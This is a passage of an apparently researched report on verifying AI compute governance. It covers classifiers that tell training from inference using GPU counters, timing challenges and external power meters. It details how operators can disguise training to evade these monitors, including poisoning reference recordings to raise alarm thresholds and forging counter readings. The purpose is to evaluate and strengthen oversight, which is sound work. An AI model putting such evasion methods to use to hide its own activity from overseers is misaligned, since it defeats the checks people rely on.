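None of these power studies tested a classifier, but an older project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did. The governance literature cites its result, an accuracy of about 95%, as evidence that providers could classify workloads. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released 3,430 labelled jobs from an academic cluster with two NVIDIA V100s in each GPU node. They ran the jobs themselves and labelled each with the neural network it used. The labels covered 26 variants from ten families of networks, including ResNet for images and BERT for text.

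The classifiers used seven readings from each GPU: utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, two temperatures and power. Tang and colleagues' best method identified the right variant 93% of the time from one minute of readings taken in the middle of a job. No method did better than about 83% with readings from the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading and preparing data in similar ways.

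Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, improved on this by using the whole recording. They cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows, calculated the average or the spread of the readings in each window, and gave the results to standard classifiers. The best classifiers were right at least 95% of the time. A provider could use the method in this form only after a job had finished, and the researchers left early classification for future work.

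Every labelled job was a training job, so the 95% measures only how well a classifier can tell one network from another. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari directly tested how well a classifier can tell training from inference.

The figure may also be too high even for the original task. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, nearly six per job. Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the recordings at random between training and test sets without keeping recordings from the same job together, and they do not report a test on entirely new jobs. GPUs working on one job tend to behave alike, so a classifier could have done well by matching test recordings to jobs in its training data.

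Heim and colleagues cite the 95% result and then give three reasons why such findings may not carry over to production:

1. The researchers mostly generated the labelled data themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than real customers' would be.
2. The studies covered few hardware configurations and scales.
3. Even a 5% error rate may be too high.

The first objection seems the strongest. Customers write their own software, change it often and may have a reason to disguise it. A provider that cannot see inside their virtual machines cannot easily collect correct labels for these workloads. The second objection applies to the MIT data, but Heim and colleagues note that providers tend to specialise in a few configurations. They suggest that a provider could run known workloads on each of its large configurations and train a classifier for each, although this would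 bring back the problem of self-generated labels.

The third objection becomes more serious as the provider checks more jobs. Suppose it checks 2,000 jobs in a year, of which 10 are reportable training runs, and its classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs along with about 100 permitted jobs, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistaken. If it first used billing records to narrow the pool to the 100 largest jobs, and these included all 10 reportable runs, the same classifier would raise only four or five false alarms. The provider could then ask the customers whose jobs were flagged for a declaration before telling a regulator.

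### Public traces of language-model work

More recent data cover the right kind of model but often lack the right combination of measurements and labels. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes Microsoft's Azure LLM Inference dataset, which covers more than 44 million requests to language models over nine days. The dataset records real traffic, but it includes only inference and does not show how much power the servers drew. Microsoft's older Philly traces contain no inference because they come from a cluster used only for training.

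Combining such datasets would not solve the problem. If every training example came from one cluster and every inference example from another, a classifier could score well by learning differences between the clusters, such as different hardware or reporting intervals. It might then fail on a cluster that runs both training and inference.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a dataset of GPU power readings over time, the kind of measurement that a list of requests lacks.

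The production studies also include power readings. Patel and colleagues measured both training and inference clusters but published only part of the data and rescaled the numbers for confidentiality. Choukse and colleagues show power readings from a large training job but no matching set from inference. Neither study pairs its power readings with a count of the operations used to train a particular model, which a test of compute accounting would need.

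Cloud companies are better placed than academics to fill this gap. Patel and colleagues point out that the provider of a managed AI service can see which model is running, so it could attach reliable labels to power readings without opening a customer's virtual machine. However, its infrastructure teams would have to work with the teams that run those services, and at present the infrastructure teams tend to treat even the company's own virtual machines as black boxes.

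## Experiments with counters built into GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that used only the nine NVML counters to try to separate training from all other work, which could not be tested with the MIT data. They then spent much of the project trying to fool it.

### How the classifier works

The experiments consisted of 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to data-centre chips such as the H100 and B200.

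| Kind of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, small language models, fine-tuning, and models of 7–70 billion parameters split across GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like inference or non-AI work |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, with some image, speech and image-generation models |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

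No run used more than eight GPUs. The runs took about 65 hours in total, so they averaged less than three minutes each. Recordings this short capture a job's regular pattern of activity but little of what happens over weeks, such as crashes, restarts and changes of settings. The listed training types do not include reinforcement learning.

Rahman and Tajdari read each counter once a second and cut the readings into overlapping windows. In the main version, each window is 30 seconds long and a new one starts every 15 seconds. For each window they calculated 166 numbers, called features. Most are plain statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier. For example, if a job repeated the same cycle every ten seconds, its power readings would closely resemble those from ten seconds before.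 The remaining features include the growth in memory use and the share of the window in which the GPU was idle.

The classifier gets one reading a second, so it can follow only cycles longer than two seconds. Much of the variation in the large H100 job that Choukse and colleagues analysed was faster than that.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the data and sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power was above a certain level. The forest combines the trees' answers into a probability that the window came from training. Combinations of features evidently matter, because the forest was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% on the same task for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights.

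Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a single measurement, arithmetic intensity, could distinguish training from other work. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, and it tends to be high in training. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, chosen as likely to be confused with training, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Some configurations of prefill, the stage of inference that processes the prompt, came very close to training. A provider that relied on arithmetic intensity alone would therefore mistake some heavy inference for training, so the classifier also uses changes in the readings over time.

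### Results on new runs, new chips and new programs

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been used for testing. They kept all windows from one run in the same group, which avoids the likely flaw in the MIT tests.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall), and its false-positive rate was 3.06%. These figures come from 1,396 runs. Only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised, so the figures must cover most of the disguised runs too, although the paper presents them as a baseline without disguises. Including disguised runs makes the results somewhat more impressive. The length of the window hardly mattered, and accuracy was still 98.15% with five seconds of readings.

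A provider would also want the classifier to work on GPU models missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until they had tested all nine. Accuracy was 100% on eight of them and slightly lower on the B200 (99.8% in the paper's table, 99.4% in its text). When they trained it on a single data-centre model, accuracy on other data-centre models was consistently above 90%, but when they trained it on a single consumer model, accuracy on data-centre models was often below 50%.

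The near-perfect scores need careful interpretation because many of the same programs ran on several GPU models. The classifier had usually been trained on a program it was tested on, only with data from different hardware. Some of the "new" chips were also similar to chips in the training data, such as the 40- and 80-gigabyte versions of the A100. A provider's customers would run programs that were not in the training data for any chip. For that case, the more relevant figure is 97.6%, the average accuracy on undisguised programs when the researchers left one program out at a time.

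Even this test covers a narrow selection of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the notable gaps, along with the pipelines that companies use to process data. Serving many users is probably the most common kind of inference in a commercial data centre. Its power draw is fairly steady in Patel and colleagues' measurements, which might make it easy to recognise. However, the 3.06% could be too high or too low for a real provider, and nobody can tell which from these experiments.

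### What a 3% false-positive rate means in practice

About six in ten of the test runs were training, and 97.4% of the windows that the classifier labelled as training really were training. That percentage would be much lower for a provider searching for rare, hidden training, because training would make up a much smaller share of the runs it checked.

If 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training and the error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would catch nearly all of the 10 (98.9%) and wrongly flag about 30 of the other 990 (3.06%). About a quarter of the roughly 40 alarms would be right. With recall unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be right, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right.

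The classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose how high it must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to prefer a sensitive setting, and a provider to prefer a stricter one that avoids flagging legitimate customers. A stricter setting would also miss more training, but they report error rates for only one setting.

Training is more common on some clouds. If 300 of the 1,000 jobs were training, the classifier would raise about 318 alarms, and 93% of them would be correct. Most of those 300 jobs would presumably be lawful fine-tuning and small experiments. A provider enforcing a compute threshold would still have to work out which jobs exceeded it, because the classifier does not estimate job size.

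The example also assumes that the error rate per window can stand in for the rate per job, but the two can differ widely. An hour-long job contains 239 overlapping windows. With a 3.06% error rate, the average permitted job would get about seven false flags an hour, so a provider that investigated every flagged window would investigate nearly everyone. It could instead flag only jobs in which most windows looked like training. That rule would remove almost all the false alarms if errors fell at random, but about 3% of permitted jobs would still raise an alarm if the errors fell mainly on a few unusual jobs whose windows nearly all looked like training. The second case seems at least as likely, since a program that resembles training in one half-minute will probably resemble it in the next. Rahman and Tajdari do not give error rates for whole runs, which would settle the question for their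 data.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against attempts to hide training, acting as both attacker and defender over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how often the existing classifier still detected training, and then refitted it with examples of the disguises included. By the end they had 20 families of disguises, each a group of closely related methods.

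Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The researchers could label the examples correctly because they had written the disguises themselves. The result is less reassuring for a regulator, which would have labelled examples only of disguises it had already uncovered or thought of. The more useful test trains the classifier on all but one family of disguises and checks whether it detects the family left out. The table compares the results of this test with those of a classifier trained without any disguises.

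| Round | General kind of disguise | Detection by a classifier that has seen no disguises | Detection by a classifier that has seen other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
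| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the signs of training across GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier's workings | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier fitted only on ordinary work is not good enough, since one disguise in the second round escaped it completely. Fitting it on other disguises as well helps a lot. Average detection of a family left out of the fitting was 95.2% without the last round and 92.2% with it. An evader would not pick a disguise at random, so the weakest results matter more than the average. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. One of these, from the first round, was detected only 59% of the time and required no knowledge of the classifier.

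The 43–87% range in the last round gives the averages for two families. Disguised LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves a faint trace even when undisguised, averaged 43%, and disguised training of the whole model averaged 87%. LoRA typically takes far less computing than pre-training, so the 43% is less worrying for a threshold on large runs than for a ban on all training.

Rahman and Tajdari call the last round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Theft might not be necessary, because they have published their own classifier and invited others to try to defeat it. If a regulator used the public version, every developer would have the same inside knowledge. Keeping a privately refitted version or refitting frequently might help. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether further rounds would make the classifier generally harder to beat,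 or whether someone who can examine it will always find a way to evade it.

The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging part of the study, because frontier models are trained on many GPUs. GPUs that train one model have to exchange data in every cycle, and this exchange is one more sign of training that an evader would have to hide from a monitor. Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognise this exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. But the only traffic the nine counters measure is over the slower link between a GPU and the rest of the computer, so the classifier is more likely picking up the exchange indirectly, from its effects on power and activity. A counter for NVLink traffic exists, and adding it would be an obvious next step.

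It is hard to judge how far the 99.6% would carry over to a frontier training run. A job on tens of thousands of GPUs uses different connections between machines, and its operators may have engineers who write their own low-level code for the chip. Rahman and Tajdari tested only disguises that worked through PyTorch, a standard software framework, and did not try custom low-level code. They also reported detection rates for individual disguises without a matching false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether training the classifier to catch them made it wrongly flag permitted work more often.

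### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari think physics gives the defender a lasting advantage. Training on a token, including the backward pass, takes about three times as many operations as running inference on it, and they conclude that it also takes about three times as much energy. An evader can move the energy use around or train less, but cannot update the weights without doing the extra computation.

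The three-to-one ratio is hard to apply because it is per token, and the counters do not record tokens. Suppose that a GPU draws 600 watts for an hour, or 2.16 million joules, and that a certain model uses 0.1 joules per token in inference and 0.3 in training. The reading would fit 7.2 million tokens of training or 21.6 million tokens of inference equally well. A GPU at full load may draw about as much power either way. In that case, training uses more energy per token because each token takes longer, which an observer cannot see without knowing how many tokens the GPU processed.

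The ratio also varies more for energy than for operations, because fetching the weights for each decode step takes energy too. If the GPU is answering only a few users at once, each fetch is shared among few tokens, so a generated token could take more energy than the three-to-one rule implies, and might even take more than a token used in training.

Energy plays a smaller role in the classifier's design than the argument suggests. The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment has two stages. One forest decides whether the work is AI, and a second decides whether AI work is training or inference. They removed absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the second stage so that it would not memorise the levels of particular chips and models. The second stage therefore relies on the shape and rhythm of the signals. They added a feature for cumulative energy to help with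 the third-round disguises, but energy over a window of fixed length is average power multiplied by a constant, which is the sort of level that the second stage leaves out.

The argument supports two narrower claims. The first is that energy readings become informative when someone supplies the number of tokens. In the example above, suppose the customer's records show 10 million tokens of inference in the hour. At 0.1 joules each, those tokens account for 1 million joules and leave 1.16 million unexplained, enough to train on nearly 3.9 million tokens. With truthful records and a good estimate of energy per token for that model and load, the provider could ask about a specific discrepancy. This check requires combined telemetry because it uses the customer's records as well as the GPU counters.

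The other claim is that hiding training among other work slows it down. The 38,000 H100s that could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about two and a half years if the developer could spend only a tenth of their time on training without being noticed. Finishing in 90 days would take 380,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hiding training this way is economically unviable at frontier scale. They do not estimate the cost, though, and a company with a large user-facing service already has inference to run, so it would not waste the other nine tenths of the chips' time.

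Some disguises also use energy outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power reading with a meter at the wall socket for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. With undisguised work, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for each watt the GPU reported, so the counter appears accurate when nobody interferes with it. Four families of disguise made the rest of the computer draw 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's counters did not measure any of this extra load.

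### More detailed counters and what they cost

Collecting NVML readings adds little overhead, partly because they are coarse. WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues (2026), uses the profiling tool Nsight Compute to read 24 detailed performance counters for each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. They caution against comparing that figure directly with their own 98.2%, because WAVE does not try to separate training from inference.

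WAVE instead checks claims about a model's size, as the paper's accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, shows. The number of operations in a model's matrix multiplications and the bytes it loads from memory depend on dimensions such as the width and number of its layers, so WAVE uses the readings to infer which models could have produced them. If a customer suspects that a provider is serving a smaller model than the one they paid for, the software searches for a model below the promised minimum size that would fit the readings. If it finds one, the promise may be false.

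The tests in sept-usc's code set the claimed minimum at 75% or 125% of the model's true size. Any match the search finds at 75% is a false positive, because the claim is true. At 125% the claim is false, and the search should find a match. A similar test checks a maximum size when someone has tried to make a large model look small. The code covers the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100 GPUs.

This is more information than can be obtained from NVML counters. Model size is normally an application-level fact, and an estimate of it could be combined with the number of tokens processed to give a rough count of operations. Being able to estimate model size also makes the monitoring more intrusive. A developer that considers its model's size a trade secret could reasonably object to a provider collecting these counters, even though the provider never sees the weights.

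If Nsight Compute ran all the time, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours at the slowdown Rahman and Tajdari cite. But WAVE does not have to run continuously. The test of minimum size needs a response of only two tokens. If that response normally took a twentieth of a second, the check would take less than three seconds even at the largest slowdown. A provider could run such spot checks with little delay, but they would reveal little about what the GPU was doing the rest of the time.

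The high overhead may come from the tool rather than from detailed monitoring itself. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes a GPU design with a small monitoring unit in each of the chip's processors and a separate unit that compares the readings with a reference recording of the same program. The monitoring runs alongside the program without interrupting it, and the paper reports a minimal effect on performance. Because the design changes the hardware, a provider could not apply it to GPUs it already owns. On existing chips, the tensor-core readings that Pedersen and colleagues took across NVIDIA's clusters give an intermediate level of detail with little overhead, and Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding them to their own nine.

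### Why the counters have to be trustworthy

All of the detection rates above assume genuine readings, and the quality of the classifier makes no difference if an operator sends false ones. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results depend on when the operator is the suspect:

1. The monitoring software must get its readings from a part of the chip that the operator cannot alter.
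2. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware, and the verifier must be able to tell that they are fresh, so that the operator cannot substitute a recording of some earlier, permitted job.
3. The verifier must be able to confirm that the classifier itself is the approved one. Otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

A provider watching a tenant is in a better position, except where the tenant's virtual machine controls the GPU directly. In that case, the provider would have to use slower channels or accept readings from software that the tenant controls. Rahman and Tajdari tested neither option, so their result for tenants applies most directly to services where the provider still runs the GPU's driver.

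Current GPUs do not offer the three protections. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues write that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks that trusted execution environments, the sealed areas in some processors, could be a robust way to monitor AI while preserving privacy, but finds it unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Monfared and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite repeated successful attacks on such environments in Intel and AMD processors, and note that NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its H100 version is designed to resist. A state trying to hide a training run on its own chips could attempt such attacks.

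### Timing a GPU instead of reading its counters

Monfared and colleagues look for a method that would work even if an adversary controlled both the host and the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a task and times the reply. A GPU busy with something else has less capacity for the task and should take longer.

One type of task is a hash puzzle. A hash function H turns any input into a number that looks random, and the GPU must find an input x for which H(x) is below a target. It can only do this by trying inputs one after another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average, while the verifier can check the answer by calculating H once. If p is one in a million and the GPU can make two million attempts a second, the puzzle will take half a second on average, or a full second if other work is using half the GPU's capacity.

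Reply times depend heavily on luck, so the verifier has to average them over many rounds. It subtracts an allowance for network delay from each time and compares the average with a limit of 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. If λ is two, the limit is half a second. Because the solving times follow an exponential distribution, the typical error in the average is the average divided by the square root of the number of rounds, or about 10% after 100 rounds.

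Each of the other tasks tests a different part of the chip. Large matrix multiplications occupy the tensor cores. A chain of calculations, each needing the previous answer, tests whether the GPU has worked without interruption, because extra processors cannot speed it up. A memory test measures how fast the GPU can process data that should be in its own memory. A slow reply suggests the data are somewhere else, perhaps because another program has taken the space.

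Monfared and colleagues report that the timings reveal meaningful patterns of use, but describe them as rough indicators, not proof. The method measures whether a GPU has spare capacity, which is closer to measuring utilisation than to classifying workloads. A slow reply could mean that the GPU is busy with training, inference or a video game. A prompt reply shows that some suitable chip did the task, but not that it was the chip under inspection.

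The tasks also use up the capacity they measure. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that hash puzzles add considerable power use and heat, and expect matrix multiplication to be more efficient. Frequent testing might suit chips that are supposed to be idle, such as those an agreement has taken out of use. A provider would find it harder to justify on a GPU that a customer is renting by the hour.

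### A public standard for GPU telemetry

Another proposal is to collect better data first and deal with forged counters later. Publicly funded computing centres would publish GPU telemetry from real jobs, labelled as training, inference or non-AI work. Researchers would use the archive to build and compare classifiers, and eventually to agree on a common measurement standard. The scheme could add power meters, network sensors and cryptographic methods as they matured.

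Public projects are a sensible first source of recordings because they can provide both large jobs and accurate labels. AI companies run large jobs but have little reason to share the labels. Independent researchers can label their own data correctly, but they have few chips. Switzerland's Alps cluster, for example, has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and the Swiss AI initiative uses it to develop Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data. Recordings from such a project could show whether a classifier built on eight-GPU jobs lasting a few minutes still works on a long job across thousands of GPUs. If the computing centres also published the number of tokens processed and the size of the model, researchers could test estimates of total operations too.

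The scheme would not catch anyone, since participation would be voluntary and those who joined would be those nobody was worried about. An AI company could also present its participation as a substitute for real verification. The archive would be limited even as a research resource, because it would contain mostly cooperative work on the hardware that one country or agency prefers. Examples of disguised training would have to come from researchers who volunteered to try to evade detection.

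## Experiments and simulations with external power meters

An operator with full control of a machine could forge its GPU counter readings, but could alter an external power meter's readings only by changing the work or the power supply itself. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power. Three studies released between September and November 2026 have begun to fill that gap. Two recorded the current drawn by a single GPU, and the third simulated the power supply of a whole data centre.

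### Why a verifier might want its own meter

Shavit (2023) wrote in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring large training runs, that there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing something unrelated, such as climate modelling. Power readings might help distinguish the two, if the verifier can trust them.

Baker and colleagues explain why monitoring features inside the accelerator are hard to secure. The same chip runs the workload and reports on it, so a manufacturer that wants more secure reporting may have to delay or redesign its main product. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and millions of affected chips could need replacing. A separate sensor can be much simpler, its makers can put security ahead of speed, and technicians can add it to machines already in use.

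The operator would also have reason to distrust the sensor, since it could hide equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides examine. The operator could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what they transmit, while the verifier could seal them in tamper-evident enclosures. Securing the sensors this way would be a large undertaking if small error margins required one for every accelerator. The verifier would also still have to infer the chip's behaviour from outside, so Baker and colleagues think such methods best suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

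A separate meter can also take readings more often than a built-in sensor. NVIDIA's built-in power sensor updates only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), and the software for reading such sensors has typically returned averages. Researchers already use external meters to check the built-in ones. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports tests on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, including a comparison with an external meter. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated meter connected to the power supplies of a computer with four H100s and read every 100 milliseconds.

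### Recording the current of one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp went much faster than that, taking about ten million readings a second from the power cables of one H200. Their probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a cable and senses the magnetic field of the changing current inside. The coil does not respond to steady current, or to fluctuations slower than 34 a second. It can still reveal a slower rhythm, because the fast fluctuations grow and shrink as the GPU moves between phases of its work. But it cannot measure average power, so it could help a verifier classify a workload without showing how much energy the workload used. (Power constrains the amount of computing only weakly in any case, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*)

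The recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4–21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three forms of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. Ten five-second recordings of each model on each task gave 680 in total. Another 250 recordings came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle.

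The classifier used two random forests in sequence, like the version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment. Most of its 30 features described how the signal's strength was spread across frequencies. It correctly labelled 97% of recordings of models that were not in its training data, while labelling every recording as training would have scored 55%. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the three classes equal weight, was slightly lower at 0.955. Since training was by far the largest class, the difference suggests that errors were more common on inference and non-AI work, and some of those errors would become false alarms.

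The classifier needed far fewer than ten million readings a second. Nearly all the useful signal was below about 20 kilohertz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 hertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 94.6%. That is slightly below the rate used for CD audio, so a verifier would not need unusual recording equipment.

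They then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four general kinds of disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% for the models whose speeds they report. A classifier fitted on ordinary work and three of the disguises caught at least 99% of the fourth, except when the fourth was disguised LoRA, where it caught 48–88% (the 95% interval across the 17 models). Detection of disguised LoRA rose to 86–100% when the classifier had examples of all four disguises but none from the model under test, so an unfamiliar disguise reduced detection more than an unfamiliar model did.

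The dip during the weight update gave them another way to catch disguised LoRA. They measured how far the strength of the fluctuations dropped:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ typical level)

If the fluctuations normally measure 100 units and fall to 32, the depth is 0.68, about the median for disguised LoRA. An idle GPU's fluctuations shrink too, but the remaining signal has more high-frequency noise, so the rule also checks the frequencies in the dip. With this rule added, the classifier caught at least 98% of disguised LoRA.

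That figure needs caution because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for the disguise that had beaten their classifier. They also set its threshold so that it would produce no new false alarms on their recordings of permitted work. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did produce new false alarms.

The choice of workloads also limits the result. The inference recordings contained prefill but no decode, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. The non-AI workloads were mostly single operations repeated in a loop, which are more uniform than a real scientific program. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds to process each batch in training, so a five-second recording of that run could have missed the update. Longer recordings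 would easily solve this.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their faster probe allows quicker detection and makes disguises harder. The evidence is mixed, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also reached 98% on ordinary and disguised work with only five seconds of GPU counter data, and the two studies used different chips, models and disguises.

### Checking the current against declared work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of training and of the disguises someone has thought of. Scher and Thiergart also describe an approach that needs neither. The verifier gets temporary access to the operator's chips, records the permitted workloads, and later flags any signal that departs from those recordings. This checks whether the GPU is doing what the operator declared, so an evader has to imitate particular permitted workloads, which is harder than looking unlike training.

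In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried this on one H200 with the same kind of probe, taking about 200,000 readings a second. The recordings totaled 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idle time, using a language model with only 168 million parameters.

Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of this declared work. An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that split the data at random points. An unusual five-second window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it receives a higher score. He then scored separate recordings of decode and idle time, and set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of those windows exceeded. The recordings used for fitting and for setting the threshold together make up the reference.

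The model flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including training under five general kinds of disguise, although it had no examples of training. On a separate day of recordings, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. However, the margin was thin, as the hidden training that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629.

Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden in the middle of permitted inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the others, the median delay before the alarm was three seconds.

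The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time, with only 28 minutes of decode and no prefill. There were no false alarms during decode, but the test was too short to rule out statistically a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. That is about 150 a day from a single GPU, far too many to investigate. The true rate could be close to zero, but finding out would take much longer recordings.

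### When the reference recordings are wrong

The method relies on the reference covering everything the operator is allowed to do and nothing else. Kimpson violated this assumption in several ways to see what a verifier would notice.

| Problem with the reference | Alarms on declared work | Effect on detecting hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes caught |
| Only decode recorded | Almost constant when the GPU is idle | Real alarms hard to tell from false ones |
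| Model fitted to decode alone, but idle time helps set the threshold | None | All 188 episodes missed |
| Some training among the recordings that set the threshold | No increase | The hardest kind to detect goes unnoticed |

With only decode recorded, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. This makes it useless, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong. The third row is more dangerous because the monitor was as quiet as a working one. Idle time gets very high anomaly scores from a model fitted only to decode, so including it in the threshold recordings raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786 without anyone cheating. The scores of hidden training no longer reached the threshold.

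An operator could produce a similar failure deliberately by training while the inspectors recorded the reference. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that Kimpson had for setting the threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The threshold is the score that the top 5% of windows exceed. The training windows made up 5% of the new total of 358, so they filled that top 5% and raised the threshold into the range of their own scores. Including training in the recordings used to fit the model also weakened detection, because the model then treated training as normal. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor missed ordinary full fine-tuning completely.

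A verifier can test for these failures by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test caught the problem with the monitor in the third row, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But after the 18 windows had corrupted the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing all of the disguised training, so a test with only ordinary training would have given the verifier false confidence. Examples of disguised training are therefore useful for testing the monitor, though not for building it.

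The recordings also have to cover more than one day. In an exploratory check, a reference built from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of the decode windows recorded on other days. Kimpson recommends recording several sessions, with inspectors present to make sure no training takes place.

Fitting on the monitored GPU may matter more than the choice between the two approaches. A classifier fitted to training examples from the same GPU did nearly as well as the isolation forest. Kimpson also fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and tested them on his own. The one fitted with examples of disguised training labelled every prefill window as training, and the one fitted without them missed the hardest hidden run. The two studies processed their signals differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but they used the same model of GPU and the same kind of probe, which should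 have made the transfer easy.

An alarm from the isolation forest means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Non-AI work triggered alarms almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not in itself prove a violation. The method would suit an agreement under which a data centre runs a short list of workloads. It would work much less well for a commercial cloud, because customers constantly change their software and each new workload would need its own recordings. Kimpson did not test the method on a longer list of workloads.

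### Finding the training cycle in a data centre's power

Operators may not allow a probe on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues expect a practical meter to sit on the supply to a rack or building and take about ten readings a second, a millionth as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. Such a meter would miss the fine detail of a weight update. It could still detect the whole training cycle, which repeats roughly once a second, because the power swings of thousands of coordinated GPUs add up. On a single busy A100, the cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

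The power recordings were simulated because none were available from a real facility. The main training run repeats its cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. Computing fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the GPUs exchange data. These figures come from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which based them on published measurements. The main run uses 90% of the building's computing power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaces the main run and the small jobs stay. Power use during the simulated inference fluctuates a lot but has no regular cycle.

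The cycle's frequency drifts during a real run. Every GPU waits for the slowest, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the entire run for seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used the Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a drifting frequency, instead of the simplest method, a search for one fixed frequency.

The tracker works on five minutes of readings:

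1. It divides them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, compared with the middle value for that frame. The logarithm of this ratio is the contrast.
3. It searches for the path through the frames with the highest total contrast, subtracting one point each time the path moves to a neighbouring frequency.
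4. It divides the result by the number of frames and reports training if the score is above a threshold.
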